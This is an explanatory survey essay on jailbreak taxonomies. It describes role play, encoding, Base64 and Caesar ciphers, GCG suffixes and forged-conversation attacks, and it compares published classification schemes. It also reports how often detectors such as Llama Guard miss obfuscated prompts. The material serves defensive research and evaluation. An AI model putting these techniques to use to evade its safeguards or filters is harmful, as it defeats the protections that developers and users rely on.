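# Can taxonomies of jailbreak techniques keep pace with evolving attacks?

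## What a jailbreak taxonomy is for, and what keeping pace would mean

A jailbreak is an input or a conversation that gets an AI model to do something its safeguards are meant to prevent. The models are mostly large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, such as help with a fraud or a weapon, and often add separate filters, but these measures don't stop every jailbreak. Since 2023, hobbyists and researchers have found many ways to phrase a request so that a model answers it instead of refusing, and they keep finding more.

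Researchers sort these attacks into taxonomies, which are sets of named categories with rules for placing each attack. The lowest entries in a taxonomy are called its leaves. Some taxonomies list about ten tricks, while others have several hundred leaves. Whether a taxonomy can keep pace with attackers depends on what it is for and on how we define a few terms that researchers use loosely.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

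The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025), in its reference taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, defines a jailbreak as an attack by the system's main user "intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs". Because it refers to intent, this definition includes failed attempts. A stricter definition counts only attempts that succeed, and the difference affects scoring. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, require their main filter to block every successful jailbreak but allow it to pass or block failed ones.

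In prompt injection, in its most common sense, the attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads while working for someone else, such as a web page, a file or the output of a software tool. The user may therefore be the victim rather than the attacker. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) separates prompt injection from jailbreaking on this basis. NIST, however, calls the hidden kind "indirect" prompt injection and also recognises a "direct" kind, in which users override the application designer's instructions. *Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models* (2025) classes all jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. Comparing counts from two taxonomies therefore requires first checking how each defines the term. An attack can also be both a prompt injection and a jailbreak, as when a planted document contains text that overrides the model's safety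 training. Iyer and colleagues treat that case as a compound of two mechanisms.

### Technique, harm category and generation method

Most jailbreaks have two parts. The payload is the harmful request, and the technique is the way the jailbreak works on the model, such as role play or encoding, regardless of the request. Piet and colleagues represent a malicious prompt as an "exploit" joined to a payload. On JailbreakChat, a website they used as a source, users uploaded and voted on templates that ended in a blank to be filled with any request, which shows why the split is natural.

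Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Text*, built a set of prompts around the same division. Some pairs keep the goal and change the framing; others keep the framing and change the goal. They also offer a simple model of why framing matters. The language model complies when

w(F) · (r − b) > U

where r lists the rewards of doing the task, b lists the penalties, w(F) is the weight that the framing F puts on each consideration, and U is a threshold learned in training. A new framing leaves r and b alone and shifts the weights, which can be enough to carry the total over the threshold. This is a postulate, borrowed from research on how wording sways people's attitudes. The split has limits too. Farzam and colleagues point out that not every goal fits every framing, since some combinations would not make a coherent prompt. Some jailbreaks also suit a single payload and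 cannot be reused, and Piet and colleagues leave those out of their data.

Two further labels describe an attack. The harm category is the kind of harm the payload concerns, such as fraud or weapons. The generation method is how someone produced the text, whether by hand, with another model, or by automated search. A harmless example shows how the labels differ. A publisher's chatbot has orders not to reveal the murderer in a new crime novel, and a reader asks it to speak as the book's detective, reminiscing about the case. The payload is the question of who the murderer is. The table changes one thing about this example at a time.

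| Version of the attack | Technique | Harm category | Generation method |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reader asks the "detective" who did it | Role play | Spoilers | By hand |
| The reader drops the detective and asks in Morse code | Encoding | Spoilers | By hand |
| The reader asks the "detective" for the author's home address | Role play | Privacy | By hand |
| Another model writes the reader's original message | Role play | Spoilers | Another model |

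*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a test from the industry consortium MLCommons, makes the same distinction between technique and harm category, calling them "attack" and "hazard". It uses "risk" to mean the likelihood of a harmful outcome combined with its severity. The practical reason for classifying techniques separately, according to NIST, is that the same ones often work across different models and kinds of misuse, so they can be listed without deciding which misuse a developer wants to stop.

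Classifying attacks by how they are generated causes more confusion. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) is a program that searches for a string of characters that, when added to a request, makes a model more likely to comply. Iyer and colleagues list the program under generation methods but classify the string it produces as obfuscation, meaning that it disguises the request. NIST divides attacks first by how they were produced and names role play and encoding only under manual attacks. A role-play prompt written by a model could therefore be classified as automated because of how it was produced, or as manual because that is where NIST lists role play.

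### Detectors and their errors

A detector is a classifier or a prompted language model that flags jailbreak attempts. It is separate from the model it protects, so its owner can retrain it far more often than that model.

Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey paper in computer security), sort detectors by when they act. Input detectors read the prompt before the model does, so blocking a prompt there avoids generating an answer. Output detectors read the finished answer, where the harm may be plain even if the prompt disguised it. Internal detectors read the numbers the model computes between prompt and answer. Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in a second *SoK*, use nearly the same division. These positions have different drawbacks. An output detector may flag a harmful answer to a prompt that contained no jailbreak, and an internal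 detector needs access that companies selling closed models do not give to outsiders.

An attack on a guarded system succeeds only if the detector lets it through and the model produces the harmful answer. Developers can therefore stack detectors. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) measures the share of confirmed jailbreaks that its input check misses and the share of those misses that its output check catches. In a hypothetical case where the input check misses 10% of jailbreaks and the output check catches 80% of those, 2% would get through.

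Two rates describe how a detector fails:

- False negative rate = jailbreaks missed ÷ all jailbreaks
- False positive rate = harmless inputs flagged ÷ all harmless inputs

Many papers report a "detection" or "defence" success rate, which for a detector on its own is one minus the false negative rate. The false negative and false positive rates each mean little without the other, because a detector that flags everything misses nothing. Piet and colleagues therefore compare false negative rates at a fixed false positive rate of 1%. PromptGuard, an existing detector, missed 13.1% of jailbreaks, while a detector that they retrained continually missed 0.2%.

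Even a 1% false positive rate produces many false alarms when jailbreaks are rare. At that rate, a service that receives a million harmless messages and 1,000 jailbreaks a day would flag 10,000 harmless messages. Even if it caught every jailbreak, ten in eleven flags would be wrong. At a rate of 0.1%, about half would be wrong. On one set of harmless prompts, *GuardrailAgent* reports false positive rates of 0.1% for Llama Guard 4, 0.6% for PromptGuard, 1.6% for its own system and 2.2% for OpenAI's moderation tool.

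Scores that combine the two rates can hide this. *DecipherGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) uses the geometric mean of the defence success rate and one minus the false positive rate. A detector that catches every jailbreak but flags a tenth of harmless traffic scores 94.9%. A detector that misses a tenth of jailbreaks but never raises a false alarm gets the same score, though few operators would consider the two equally good.

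### What people use a taxonomy for

The simplest use of a taxonomy is to describe attacks with shared names. Without them, researchers count one attack many times. Iyer and colleagues found GCG under 29 names in 376 papers. Duplicate names make the field look more inventive than it is and make it hard to tell whether two papers tested the same attack.

A taxonomy also helps evaluators choose test cases. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* first measures ordinary safety by giving the model a "seed prompt", a plain hazardous request, and checking whether the answer is unacceptable. It then transforms the seed with a jailbreak technique and checks again. The jailbreak test measures the drop in safety between the two runs. Yang and colleagues also transformed prompts this way, applying each of ten techniques from three categories to 1,879 unsafe prompts to get 18,790 jailbreak prompts. Such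 a test covers only the techniques in its taxonomy, and the score doesn't show whether any are missing.

The third use is to build the detector itself. Developers can train a classifier on labelled examples from each category, or put the list of categories into a language model's instructions. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) tested the second approach with GPT-5 on 91 conversations in which a jailbreak had worked. GPT-5 recognised 60 of them (65.9%) without the taxonomy and 71 (78.0%) with it. This result is encouraging, but the evidence is limited. All 91 conversations were jailbreaks, so the experiment could not show whether adding the taxonomy also makes GPT-5 flag more harmless conversations. The team had also refined its categories on attacks from the same exercise that supplied the conversations.

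### Three tests of keeping pace

These uses can fail separately, so "keeping pace" is better treated as three questions, each with its own measurement.

1. Placement: can each new attack be placed in a category?
2. Detection: does a detector built on the old categories catch it?
3. Revision: how long does the list take to change when it must?

Iyer and colleagues extracted 2,521 distinct attacks from 932 papers and matched 93.6% of them to a leaf of their taxonomy. On review, they dropped the rest as out of scope or not attacks. But they had those papers when they built the taxonomy, so the match rate does not predict how well it would cover next year's attacks. They also estimate that about 18% of newly reported attacks add something the taxonomy did not have. Some leaves are also very broad. Sixty of them each hold ten or more different techniques, and the largest, for subtle alterations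 to images, holds 126. A category called "other" could hold every attack, so placing an attack is useful only if readers can learn from the category what the attack has in common with the others in it.

Testing whether detection keeps pace requires a detector and attacks newer than its training data. A detector that works well at first can miss more attacks over time. Piet and colleagues trained one on a single month of data, and its false negative rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the following nine months.

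NIST issued the first edition of its guidelines in January 2024 and the revised edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), fourteen months later, in March 2025. The revision restructured the section on generative AI. In June 2025 NIST added a note about an error to the report's web page and left the correction to a future revision. This pace is not obviously a fault in a reference document, since people who cite its terms want them to stay the same, but a red team choosing next month's test cases needs faster updates. How long a taxonomy takes to catch up with an attack also depends on what counts as catching up, because a new category may appear in print well before anyone adds it to a test set or trains a detector on it. Not every new attack requires a revision, since a new variant of role play, for example, needs no new category.

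A taxonomy can do well on one of these tests and badly on another, and obfuscation is the clearest example. Giarrusso and colleagues include misspellings, split words, paraphrase, rare languages, ciphers and instructions inside images in this broad category. A new cipher will therefore be easy to classify.

For a detector, by contrast, a single category label can cover techniques that differ widely in how hard they are to catch. Yang and colleagues ran Llama Guard 3, an open safety classifier from Meta, on plain unsafe prompts, and it caught 81.64% of them. They then disguised the prompts in three ways, all of which they class as obfuscation. Llama Guard caught 32.73% of those translated into Zulu, 4.84% of those in a Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter along the alphabet, and 2.55% of those in Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits. The team added a separate tool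 for each disguise: a Base64 decoder, a program to undo the Caesar cipher, and a language detector connected to a translation service. It also fine-tuned the classifier on examples of all ten techniques in the study. Detection rose to 98.74% for Base64, 84.91% for the Caesar cipher and 76.33% for Zulu. None of the added tools is designed to undo a different cipher. The fine-tuned classifier might still flag one, but showing that would require testing it on a technique absent from its training data.

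The same category may work well for a detector inside the model. *TrajGuard* (2026) also finds that Llama Guard 3 does badly on enciphered prompts, and monitors the model's internal states while it writes its answer. To answer an enciphered request, the model has to work out what it means, and the harmful meaning then becomes detectable, more or less whatever the cipher. With this defence in place, about 14% of the cipher attacks still succeeded on average. Whether a category is too broad therefore depends on whether its attacks share something the detector can pick up.

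Conversely, detection can succeed where no category exists. A second system from Piet and colleagues strips the payload from a suspicious prompt, attaches what is left to questions already known to be harmful, and checks whether a model now answers them. It uses no list of techniques, and it detected attacks found by automated search, a kind absent from the training data of their main detector. An analyst who receives an alert from this system knows that the attack works, but still has to find out how it works and which other attacks resemble it.

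## Choosing what to classify by: the published taxonomies compared

Anyone who builds a taxonomy of jailbreaks has to decide which similarities between attacks count, because two attacks can be alike in one respect and different in another. Suppose one prompt casts the model as a character in a play and another argues politely for an answer. They share almost no wording, but both may work because the model's training to be helpful outweighs its training to refuse. A third prompt may use the same character as the first but come from a search program instead of a person.

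*PIAtlas* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) compared 44 published schemes for jailbreaks and prompt injection and found no agreement on what to classify by. Some schemes sort by the attacker's goal, others by the channel that carries the attack or the stage of an intrusion, and many mix several properties. For jailbreaks, the main candidates are the prompt's wording, how it works, the weakness in training that it exploits, and how it was produced.

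### Wording and mechanism

An early scheme sorts prompts by their wording. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, worked from 78 prompts on the JailbreakChat website. Three of the researchers classified the prompts independently, starting from eight patterns in an online guide, and then agreed on ten, such as asking the model to play a character or to continue a text. They then grouped the ten patterns into three types by apparent intention: pretending, attention shifting, and privilege escalation, a direct attempt to get round the restrictions.

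Such a scheme is easy to apply because an annotator needs only the prompt and no knowledge of the model. However, it reflects what people were posting when the researchers collected their sample. It also separates prompts that work for the same reason if they look different.

Giarrusso and colleagues sort by mechanism, meaning the main way in which a prompt gets past the safeguards. Their seven families are:

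- impersonation and fictional scenarios
- privilege escalation
- persuasion
- cognitive overload, which buries the request in a long or complicated task
- encoding and obfuscation
- goal conflict, which gives the model aims that clash with its safety training
- data poisoning, which here means corrupting the conversation with false premises or bad examples, not tampering with training data

The families contain 31 techniques, some of which are divided further. The team built much of the scheme by merging earlier lists and recording which old category corresponds to which new one. Those cross-references may be the most useful part of the scheme for someone comparing two papers that use different names.

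The drawback is that annotators can read a prompt's wording but have to infer its mechanism. Giarrusso and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap. They describe hiding a harmful task inside a harmless-looking instruction as goal conflict that overlaps with cognitive overload, and say that placing instructions inside a file or a code comment often combines obfuscation with overload. They let annotators give an attack several labels to handle this, but annotators still have to guess what the prompt does to the model.

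### Causes in training

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, in *Jailbroken* (2023), proposed that safety training fails in two ways. Their terms recur throughout the later literature.

**Competing objectives** are things the model has learned to do that can conflict. Developers train a model both to be helpful and to avoid harm, and a prompt can make helpfulness outweigh avoiding harm. The publisher's chatbot from the earlier example has learned both to play along with a reader's story and to keep the murderer's name secret. Asking it to speak as the detective brings these two habits into conflict.

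**Mismatched generalization** occurs when a model's safety training covers a much narrower range of text than the training that gave it most of its abilities. The model may then understand a request in a form that never appeared in its safety training. This is the likely explanation if a chatbot refuses a question written in English but answers the same question written in Morse code.

Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, restate these ideas in terms of regions of text and add a third weakness. Let S be the text the model learned from in its first, general training. Let H be the responses that the later preference training marks as helpful, and U the responses it marks as harmful. In set notation, their account comes to this:

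- Competing objectives: H ∩ U, the responses that are both helpful and harmful.
- Mismatched generalization: the part of S that the preference data does not reach.
- Lack of robustness: the parts of U with too few examples, where a small change to the input can defeat the safeguard.

A fourth category, "mixed attacks", covers attacks that combine at least two of these. Peláez-González and colleagues kept the same four categories in the 2026 journal version.

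The scheme links each attack to something a developer could fix, but it is hard to apply from outside. The second and third weaknesses differ only in whether examples are absent or scarce, and nobody outside the company can count the examples for a closed model. In practice, Peláez-González and colleagues seem to use a different test. Nearly all of the 18 text attacks in their table for lack of robustness are products of an automated search. The table sorts them by the attacker's access to the model, the kind of change made to the text, its readability and the search method, so this part of the taxonomy classifies attacks partly by how they are generated rather than by their cause.

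Zhou, Sun and Meng (2026), in *From Attack Surfaces to Actual Operations*, try to keep the two apart by classifying every attack twice. Their first classification concerns the weakness, of which they recognise four. Two come from training:

- Out-of-distribution inputs are forms that safety training covered poorly, which is close to mismatched generalization.
- Implicit patterns are human habits that the model absorbed from its training text, such as deferring to authority or staying in a role.

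The other two come from the way the model processes text and generates an answer:

- Attention dilution means that long or distracting material draws the model's attention away from the harmful part.
- Prefix dependency means that a model which has begun to comply tends to carry on, because it does not go back to reconsider what it has written.

These four weaknesses divide further into nine exploitation methods. The second classification is operational and covers how many rounds of interaction an attack takes, whether its text reads naturally, which models the attacker needs access to, and whether another language model writes or grades the prompts.

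All three authors independently labelled 43 attack methods from 36 papers and then settled their differences. They gave composite attacks several labels. By a count from their table, 31 of the 43 methods exploit more than one of the four weaknesses, and 34 carry the label "implicit pattern", so that label does little to tell attacks apart. Some placements are also hard to follow. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the suffix-searching program described earlier, usually produces gibberish strings, yet Zhou and colleagues class them partly under implicit patterns, a category they define by human behaviour.

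### Generation method and attacker access

Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreakRadar*, sorted 17 attacks by asking two questions. Does the attack change the harmful question at all? If so, how does the attacker produce the changed version? The first question separates out a single attack, which leaves the question alone and varies the settings that control how the model picks its words. The second gives five more categories:

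- Human-based attacks use prompts that people posted online.
- Obfuscation-based attacks disguise the question.
- Heuristic-based attacks mutate existing prompts by trial and error.
- Feedback-based attacks revise a prompt in response to a signal from the target model or a score.
- Fine-tuning-based attacks train a separate model to write jailbreaks.

Classifying attacks by how they were produced has one clear success. It can predict how detectable an attack is, at least when the method leaves traces in the text. Chu and colleagues ran the attacks on nine models, using 160 forbidden questions, and then added eight defences. Attacks that started from well-known human prompts often succeeded against undefended models, but the prompts they produced were so uniform that the defences stopped nearly all of them. PromptGuard alone cut the success rate of one heuristic-based attack, the most successful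 in the study before defences, to 0%. Two feedback-based attacks that write varied, natural prompts still succeeded more than 15% of the time with all eight defences in place.

The categories are less uniform than this suggests. "Obfuscation-based" describes a technique, and a search program could also produce an obfuscated prompt. Within that category, average success rates ranged from 16% for requests in Base64 to 63% for an attack that substitutes harmless-looking synonyms. One attack in the study combines Base64 with instructions about the answer's opening and style. Chu and colleagues classify it only as obfuscation, so the label omits those instructions.

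Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) address the same problem in *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* by explicitly classifying any attack that could fit several types under its dominant mechanism. Their seven types cover 34 attacks. Giving each attack a single label keeps counting simple, since the shares add up to 100%. But they give no test for dominance, so two careful annotators could disagree about a role-play prompt that another model revised over several turns.

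The two schemes classify some published attacks differently. Chu and colleagues put GCG in the same category as PAIR, in which one language model rewrites prompts for another, because both learn from feedback. Xu and colleagues separate them, calling GCG "logprobe-based" because it relies on the model's internal signals, and PAIR "LLM-based". They group GCG with AutoDAN, which evolves readable prompts from human-written ones and which Chu and colleagues call heuristic.

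Hong and colleagues first divide attacks by access, into black-box attacks, which use only the model's inputs and outputs, and white-box attacks, which use its internal parameters or its training process. They then classify by technique, breaking attacks into small units that can overlap, so one attack may have several. Dividing attacks by access helps a company decide which threats apply to it, since an attacker who needs the parameters cannot work directly on a model that the company keeps private. It is less useful for detecting attacks from the prompt text, because the same text can belong to both categories. For example, someone can find a suffix on an open model and paste it into a closed one, which makes the attack white-box in origin and black-box in use.

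### Attackers' own accounts

The remaining approach is to ask the people who attack the models. Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023), in *Summon a Demon and Bind it*, interviewed 28 people who were trying to make language models misbehave, including professional security testers, artists and hobbyists. The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, within weeks of ChatGPT's release. The researchers used grounded theory, a sociological method that builds categories from interview material instead of testing a prior hypothesis. They identified five categories, 12 strategies and 35 techniques. Most technique names are the interviewees' own words, while the researchers named the strategies and categories.

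This source records behaviour that a collection of prompts would miss. Some interviewees kept asking for another answer until they got one they wanted, started a fresh conversation, or raised the "temperature", a setting that makes a model's word choices more random. None of these methods needs a special prompt, so a scheme based on wording has nothing to classify. Chu and colleagues do have a category for changed settings.

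The same choice of source also limits the study, which covers only what people do by hand. Inie and colleagues do not claim that the list is exhaustive, and they expected many entries to be out of date by publication. *Summon a demon and bind it* appeared in *PLOS ONE* in January 2025, two years after the last interview.

The list is still useful in practice. 0din's *Jailbreak Taxonomy*, part of a bounty programme that pays people for reporting flaws in AI models, takes its three levels of category, strategy and technique from the study. This makes sense because the programme's reports come from the same sort of people as those in the study. Someone submitting a jailbreak knows what they tried and can pick it from a list, but usually can't say which gap in the training data made it work.

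The table compares the schemes. In the last column, "yes" means that one attack may have several labels.

| Scheme | Sorts by | Number of categories | Source material | Several labels? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Wording | 3 types, 10 patterns | 78 prompts from one website | Yes |
| Giarrusso and colleagues | Mechanism | 7 families, 31 techniques | Earlier taxonomies and 1,364 test conversations | Yes |
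| Peláez-González and colleagues | Cause in training | 3 weaknesses and "mixed" | Published attacks | No; combinations go under "mixed" |
| Zhou and colleagues | Weakness exploited, then operation | 4 weaknesses, 9 exploitation methods; 4 operational dimensions | 43 methods from 36 papers | Yes |
| Chu and colleagues | Generation method | 6 | 17 published attacks | No |
| Xu and colleagues | Dominant mechanism | 7 | 34 published attacks | No |
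| Hong and colleagues | Attacker access, then technique | 2 access levels, with techniques below | Published attacks | Yes |
| Inie and colleagues | Attackers' accounts | 5 categories, 12 strategies, 35 techniques | 28 interviews | Techniques can combine, but the study labels no set of attacks |

### Three attacks in four schemes

Three attacks illustrate these differences. The first is a role-play prompt that someone wrote by hand and posted online. The second is a harmful request encoded in Base64. The third is a plain request followed by a meaningless string that a program like GCG found. The table classifies each attack under four schemes, one for each kind of axis.

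| Attack | Mechanism (Giarrusso and colleagues) | Cause (Peláez-González and colleagues) | Generation method (Chu and colleagues) | Attackers' accounts (Inie and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role play | Impersonation | Competing objectives | Human-based | Fictionalizing: roleplaying |
| Encoded request | Encoding and obfuscation | Mismatched generalization | Obfuscation-based | Language: code and encode |
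| Suffix found by a program | Encoding and obfuscation, or "Automatic Attacks" | Lack of robustness | Feedback-based | No place |

The taxonomies come closest to agreeing on encoded requests, because the encoding is visible in the text and suggests why the attack works.

The suffix is the hardest attack to classify. Inie and colleagues studied manual attacks, so their taxonomy doesn't include it, although one of their interviewees predicted that attackers would give up English for instructions that confuse the model in unforeseeable ways. Giarrusso and colleagues classify it in two different ways. In their taxonomy, the obfuscation family includes a technique for short trigger phrases, including those found by optimisation. But when they labelled conversations, they put attacks that relied mainly on such triggers under "Automatic Attacks", a category outside the seven families. A count of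 obfuscation in their data would therefore miss attacks that belong to the obfuscation family in their taxonomy.

The classification of a role-play prompt can change with how the attacker produced it. Suppose a genetic algorithm, a program that repeatedly mutates and recombines its best attempts, starts from the posted prompt and produces a slightly different one that is still a readable role play. Chu and colleagues would now class it as heuristic-based, which is fair, since they set out to record how attackers make their prompts. But Peláez-González and colleagues list attacks of this type under lack of robustness, so their explanation of why the attack works also changes, from a conflict of objectives to a shortage of examples. It is hard to see why the model's reason for complying with nearly the same text should depend on whether a person or a program edited it.

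Many of the disagreements between schemes are harmless. "Role play", "competing objectives" and "human-based" can all be true of one prompt, because they describe different aspects of it. Disagreements are harder to resolve when two schemes explain the same thing differently. Peláez-González and colleagues attribute the success of the suffix to thin safety training. Zhou and colleagues attribute it largely to prefix dependency, meaning that the suffix pushes the model to begin a compliant answer, which it then continues. Both explanations could be partly right, but more safety examples would address the first problem, while a check as the model writes would address the second.

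Another technique fills a long prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests. Giarrusso and colleagues call this data poisoning, and Peláez-González and colleagues call it competing objectives. Zhou and colleagues link it to three of the four weaknesses in their scheme. Damianakis and Psounis classify prompt injections by the part of the text the attacker manipulates, and they treat this technique as forged conversation. Anyone combining results from these papers would first have to relabel the attacks.

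### Whether longer lists mean more new attacks

The number of categories in a taxonomy depends partly on how finely it divides the material. Splitting each of ten categories into five, for example, produces fifty categories without any new attacks. The growth from about ten entries to several hundred may therefore partly reflect finer divisions, not just more inventive attackers.

The published schemes suggest that how finely a taxonomy divides techniques matters a great deal. In *Don't Listen To Me*, Yu and colleagues (2024) collected 448 jailbreak prompts from websites, forums and chat groups, nearly six times as many as Liu and colleagues, but sorted them into the same number of patterns, ten. The organisers of HackAPrompt, a public competition in 2023, gathered about 600,000 adversarial prompts and listed 29 techniques, while Inie and colleagues listed 35 from 28 interviews. The competition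 may have limited variety, since almost every task was to make the model print one fixed phrase.

A taxonomy's date does not explain its number of categories well either. The list of 35 techniques comes from interviews that ended in January 2023, and the 31 techniques of Giarrusso and colleagues date from 2025. The count also depends on how finely an author divides the techniques. Zeng and colleagues had earlier divided persuasion into 40 techniques, which Giarrusso and colleagues reduced to six. The two lists cover much the same methods, so a chart of category counts would rise or fall sharply depending on which list it used.

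Damianakis and Psounis offer a better test because they hold the categories fixed. They compared 1,488 categories from the 44 schemes with their own six classes and found none that required a seventh. They placed 779 in at least one class and judged that the other 709 described something else, such as the attacker's goal or the delivery channel. This is good evidence that many differently named categories overlap.

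It is weaker evidence that attackers have stopped inventing. The six classes are very broad, and one of them covers any plain command, so it applies to over 99% of the labelled benchmark attacks. A category that fits none of the classes can also go into the pile of 709. The subject is prompt injection, although many of the 44 schemes cover jailbreaks too. To measure novelty, one would have to fix a list at a useful level of detail, write down the rules for a match, and count the later attacks that don't fit. Iyer and colleagues' estimate of how many newly reported attacks add something is closer to this than any comparison of list lengths.

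### Which categories should last longest

Categories based on specific wording probably go out of date fastest. Inie and colleagues observed that techniques become outdated sooner than the strategies behind them, because developers keep updating their models against known prompts. The results of Chu and colleagues partly support this. One famous role-play prompt succeeded on 99% of questions against Vicuna, an early open model, and on none against Llama 3. But it succeeded on every question against DeepSeek-V3, the newest model they tested. Evaluators should be slow to delete old entries, because an old prompt can still work on models whose developers have not addressed it.

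Categories based on access change as much with the features companies offer as with what attackers do. Some attacks need the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next words, and others need the ability to write the first words of its answer. A provider can stop both by withdrawing those features. New features can also open new routes for attack, as Zhou and colleagues warn about services that expose confidence scores from document retrieval.

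Categories based on causes in training seem the most likely to last. Some requests will bring helpfulness and harmlessness into conflict as long as developers train one model for both, and safety training will have gaps as long as general training covers far more text. Peláez-González and colleagues expect these gaps to widen when models gain new kinds of input, such as images, because developers can scrape general training data from the web but have to make much of the safety data by hand. Wei and colleagues proposed these two causes in 2023, and the schemes of 2025 and 2026 still use them, with additions.

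Classifying attacks by the weakness they exploit can also point to attacks that nobody has tried, which a list of known wordings can't do. If safety training covers unusual forms of text poorly, a form no one has used is reasonable to test next. Zhou and colleagues suggest specialist jargon and notation systems, which they say researchers have hardly explored. Their main argument for classifying by weakness is that it helps defenders anticipate new attacks, whereas sorting attacks by how people carry them out leaves defenders reacting to one method after another.

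The case for classifying by cause is good, but part of the durability comes from breadth, since a category that can hold almost anything will rarely need revision. What belongs in the category can also change while its name stays the same. Once a developer adds a cipher to a model's safety training, that cipher no longer exploits a gap in that model, though it may still exploit one in another. A cause is a relation between an attack and a particular model at a particular time, so a permanent label on the attack alone may be wrong for the next model.

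The breadth is a more serious problem for a detector. Mismatched generalization includes rare languages, ciphers and Base64, and Llama Guard 3 caught these at very different rates in tests by Yang and colleagues. A developer who learned only that the detector was weak on mismatched generalization would not know whether to add a translator or a decoder. Zhou and colleagues account for this limit in their scheme. They use the origin of a weakness to decide when to intervene and its type to decide what kind of remedy to try. To detect specific attacks, they use the exploitation method, which is the lowest and most detailed level and the most like the approach-based lists they criticise.

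Even a more detailed account of these causes would describe the protected model, whereas a detector is usually a different model with its own training. A role-play prompt may exploit a conflict between helpfulness and safety in a chatbot, but a classifier that only flags prompts does not have this conflict and may easily detect the familiar persona. A rare language may defeat both, because neither had enough of it in its training data. Knowing why an attack works on the chatbot is therefore most useful to the people who train the chatbot. The people who build its detector need to know what the attack looks like and what their own training data lacks.

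## Labelling attacks and using the labels

A taxonomy produces data only when someone applies it to real attacks, and two careful people can label the same prompt differently. These differences affect every result that depends on the labels, such as which technique succeeds most often or which one a detector misses.

### People, classifiers and votes

Researchers usually label small collections by hand. For *Don't Listen To Me*, three researchers read the prompts separately, proposed categories, and revised them together until they agreed on a codebook. Two coders then used it to label all 448 prompts.

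Hand labelling is too slow for very large collections, so models label many of the attacks in them. Some researchers train a classifier on examples that people have labelled. The classifier takes little compute to run, but it reproduces any errors in those examples and can't assign a category missing from them. Others give a general language model the list of categories. Iyer and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro this way for 95% of their attacks and matched the rest by name. Experts checked 200 of the model's labels and judged 92% of them correct. However, such figures depend on how strict the checker is. When two experts reviewed a sample separately, one accepted 92% of the model's labels and the other 72%.

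Attack text can also mislead a model that reads it. *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience* (Rao, Vashistha and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to judge whether attacks had worked, but the attacks occasionally jailbroke GPT-4 too.

A third option is to have several models vote on each label. Hossain, Ahad and colleagues (2026) had six small open models assign harmful requests to kinds of cyberattack and kept the majority's choice. These categories describe harms, not techniques, but the same check on the vote would suit either. Two experts labelled 300 prompts, half of them chosen because the vote had been close, and agreed with each other on 72.6%. Where the experts agreed, the models' label matched theirs 71.1% of the time. For attacks that use USB devices, the experts agreed with each other on 97.2% of the prompts, but the models' label never matched theirs. Voting can cancel models' independent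 mistakes but not a mistake that most of them share.

### Why one label is rarely enough

In *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, 97% of the 78 prompts involve pretending, 18% privilege escalation and 6% attention shifting. The shares total more than 100% because some prompts use several techniques, and people who write jailbreaks have little reason to use only one. In *Do Anything Now* (2023), Shen, Chen and colleagues collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts from online communities and found that they often combined strategies and were about one and a half times as long as ordinary prompts. For *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), researchers and GPT-4 extracted tactics from real chatbot conversations, and the researchers then mapped which tactics tend to occur together.

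Suppose the reader of the crime novel writes to the publisher's chatbot in Morse code, addresses it as the detective, and claims to be the book's editor. That message uses encoding, role play and false authority. *Don't Listen To Me* puts such messages in a separate class, "Hybrid Strategies". Using one label keeps attacks simple to count, but it doesn't record which techniques the prompt combined. Rao and colleagues prefer to give one attack several labels, so that a new combination of known techniques needs no new category.

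Giving each prompt several labels preserves more information but makes the annotator's job harder. Almost any long prompt contains a little persuasion, for example, and annotators have to decide whether a single "please, it's urgent" counts. Two annotators may agree that a prompt uses role play but disagree about all its other labels.

### Measuring agreement

The usual measure of agreement between two annotators is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement they would reach by chance:

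κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

Here P_o is the share of items on which the two annotators agree, and P_e is the share on which they would be expected to agree if each assigned labels at random, but used each label as often as they actually did. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance. Fleiss' kappa is a related measure for more than two annotators.

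Suppose two annotators each decide whether 100 prompts use role play:

| | Second annotator: yes | Second annotator: no |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator: yes | 72 | 8 |
| First annotator: no | 8 | 12 |

They agree on 84 prompts, so P_o is 0.84. Each says yes to 80% of the prompts, so by chance they would both say yes to 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% and both say no to 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. P_e is therefore 0.68, and kappa is 0.16 / 0.32 = 0.5. If each had said yes to only half of the prompts, the same 84 agreements would give a kappa of 0.68. Kappa depends on both how common a label is and how consistently people apply it. When prompts can have several labels, researchers can calculate kappa separately for each label, as in this example.

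Two of the taxonomy papers report a kappa for technique labels. *Don't Listen To Me* reports 0.873, which is high. But the researchers drew up the codebook from the same prompts and collected only prompts that read naturally, so the figure doesn't show how well the categories would fit new or stranger attacks.

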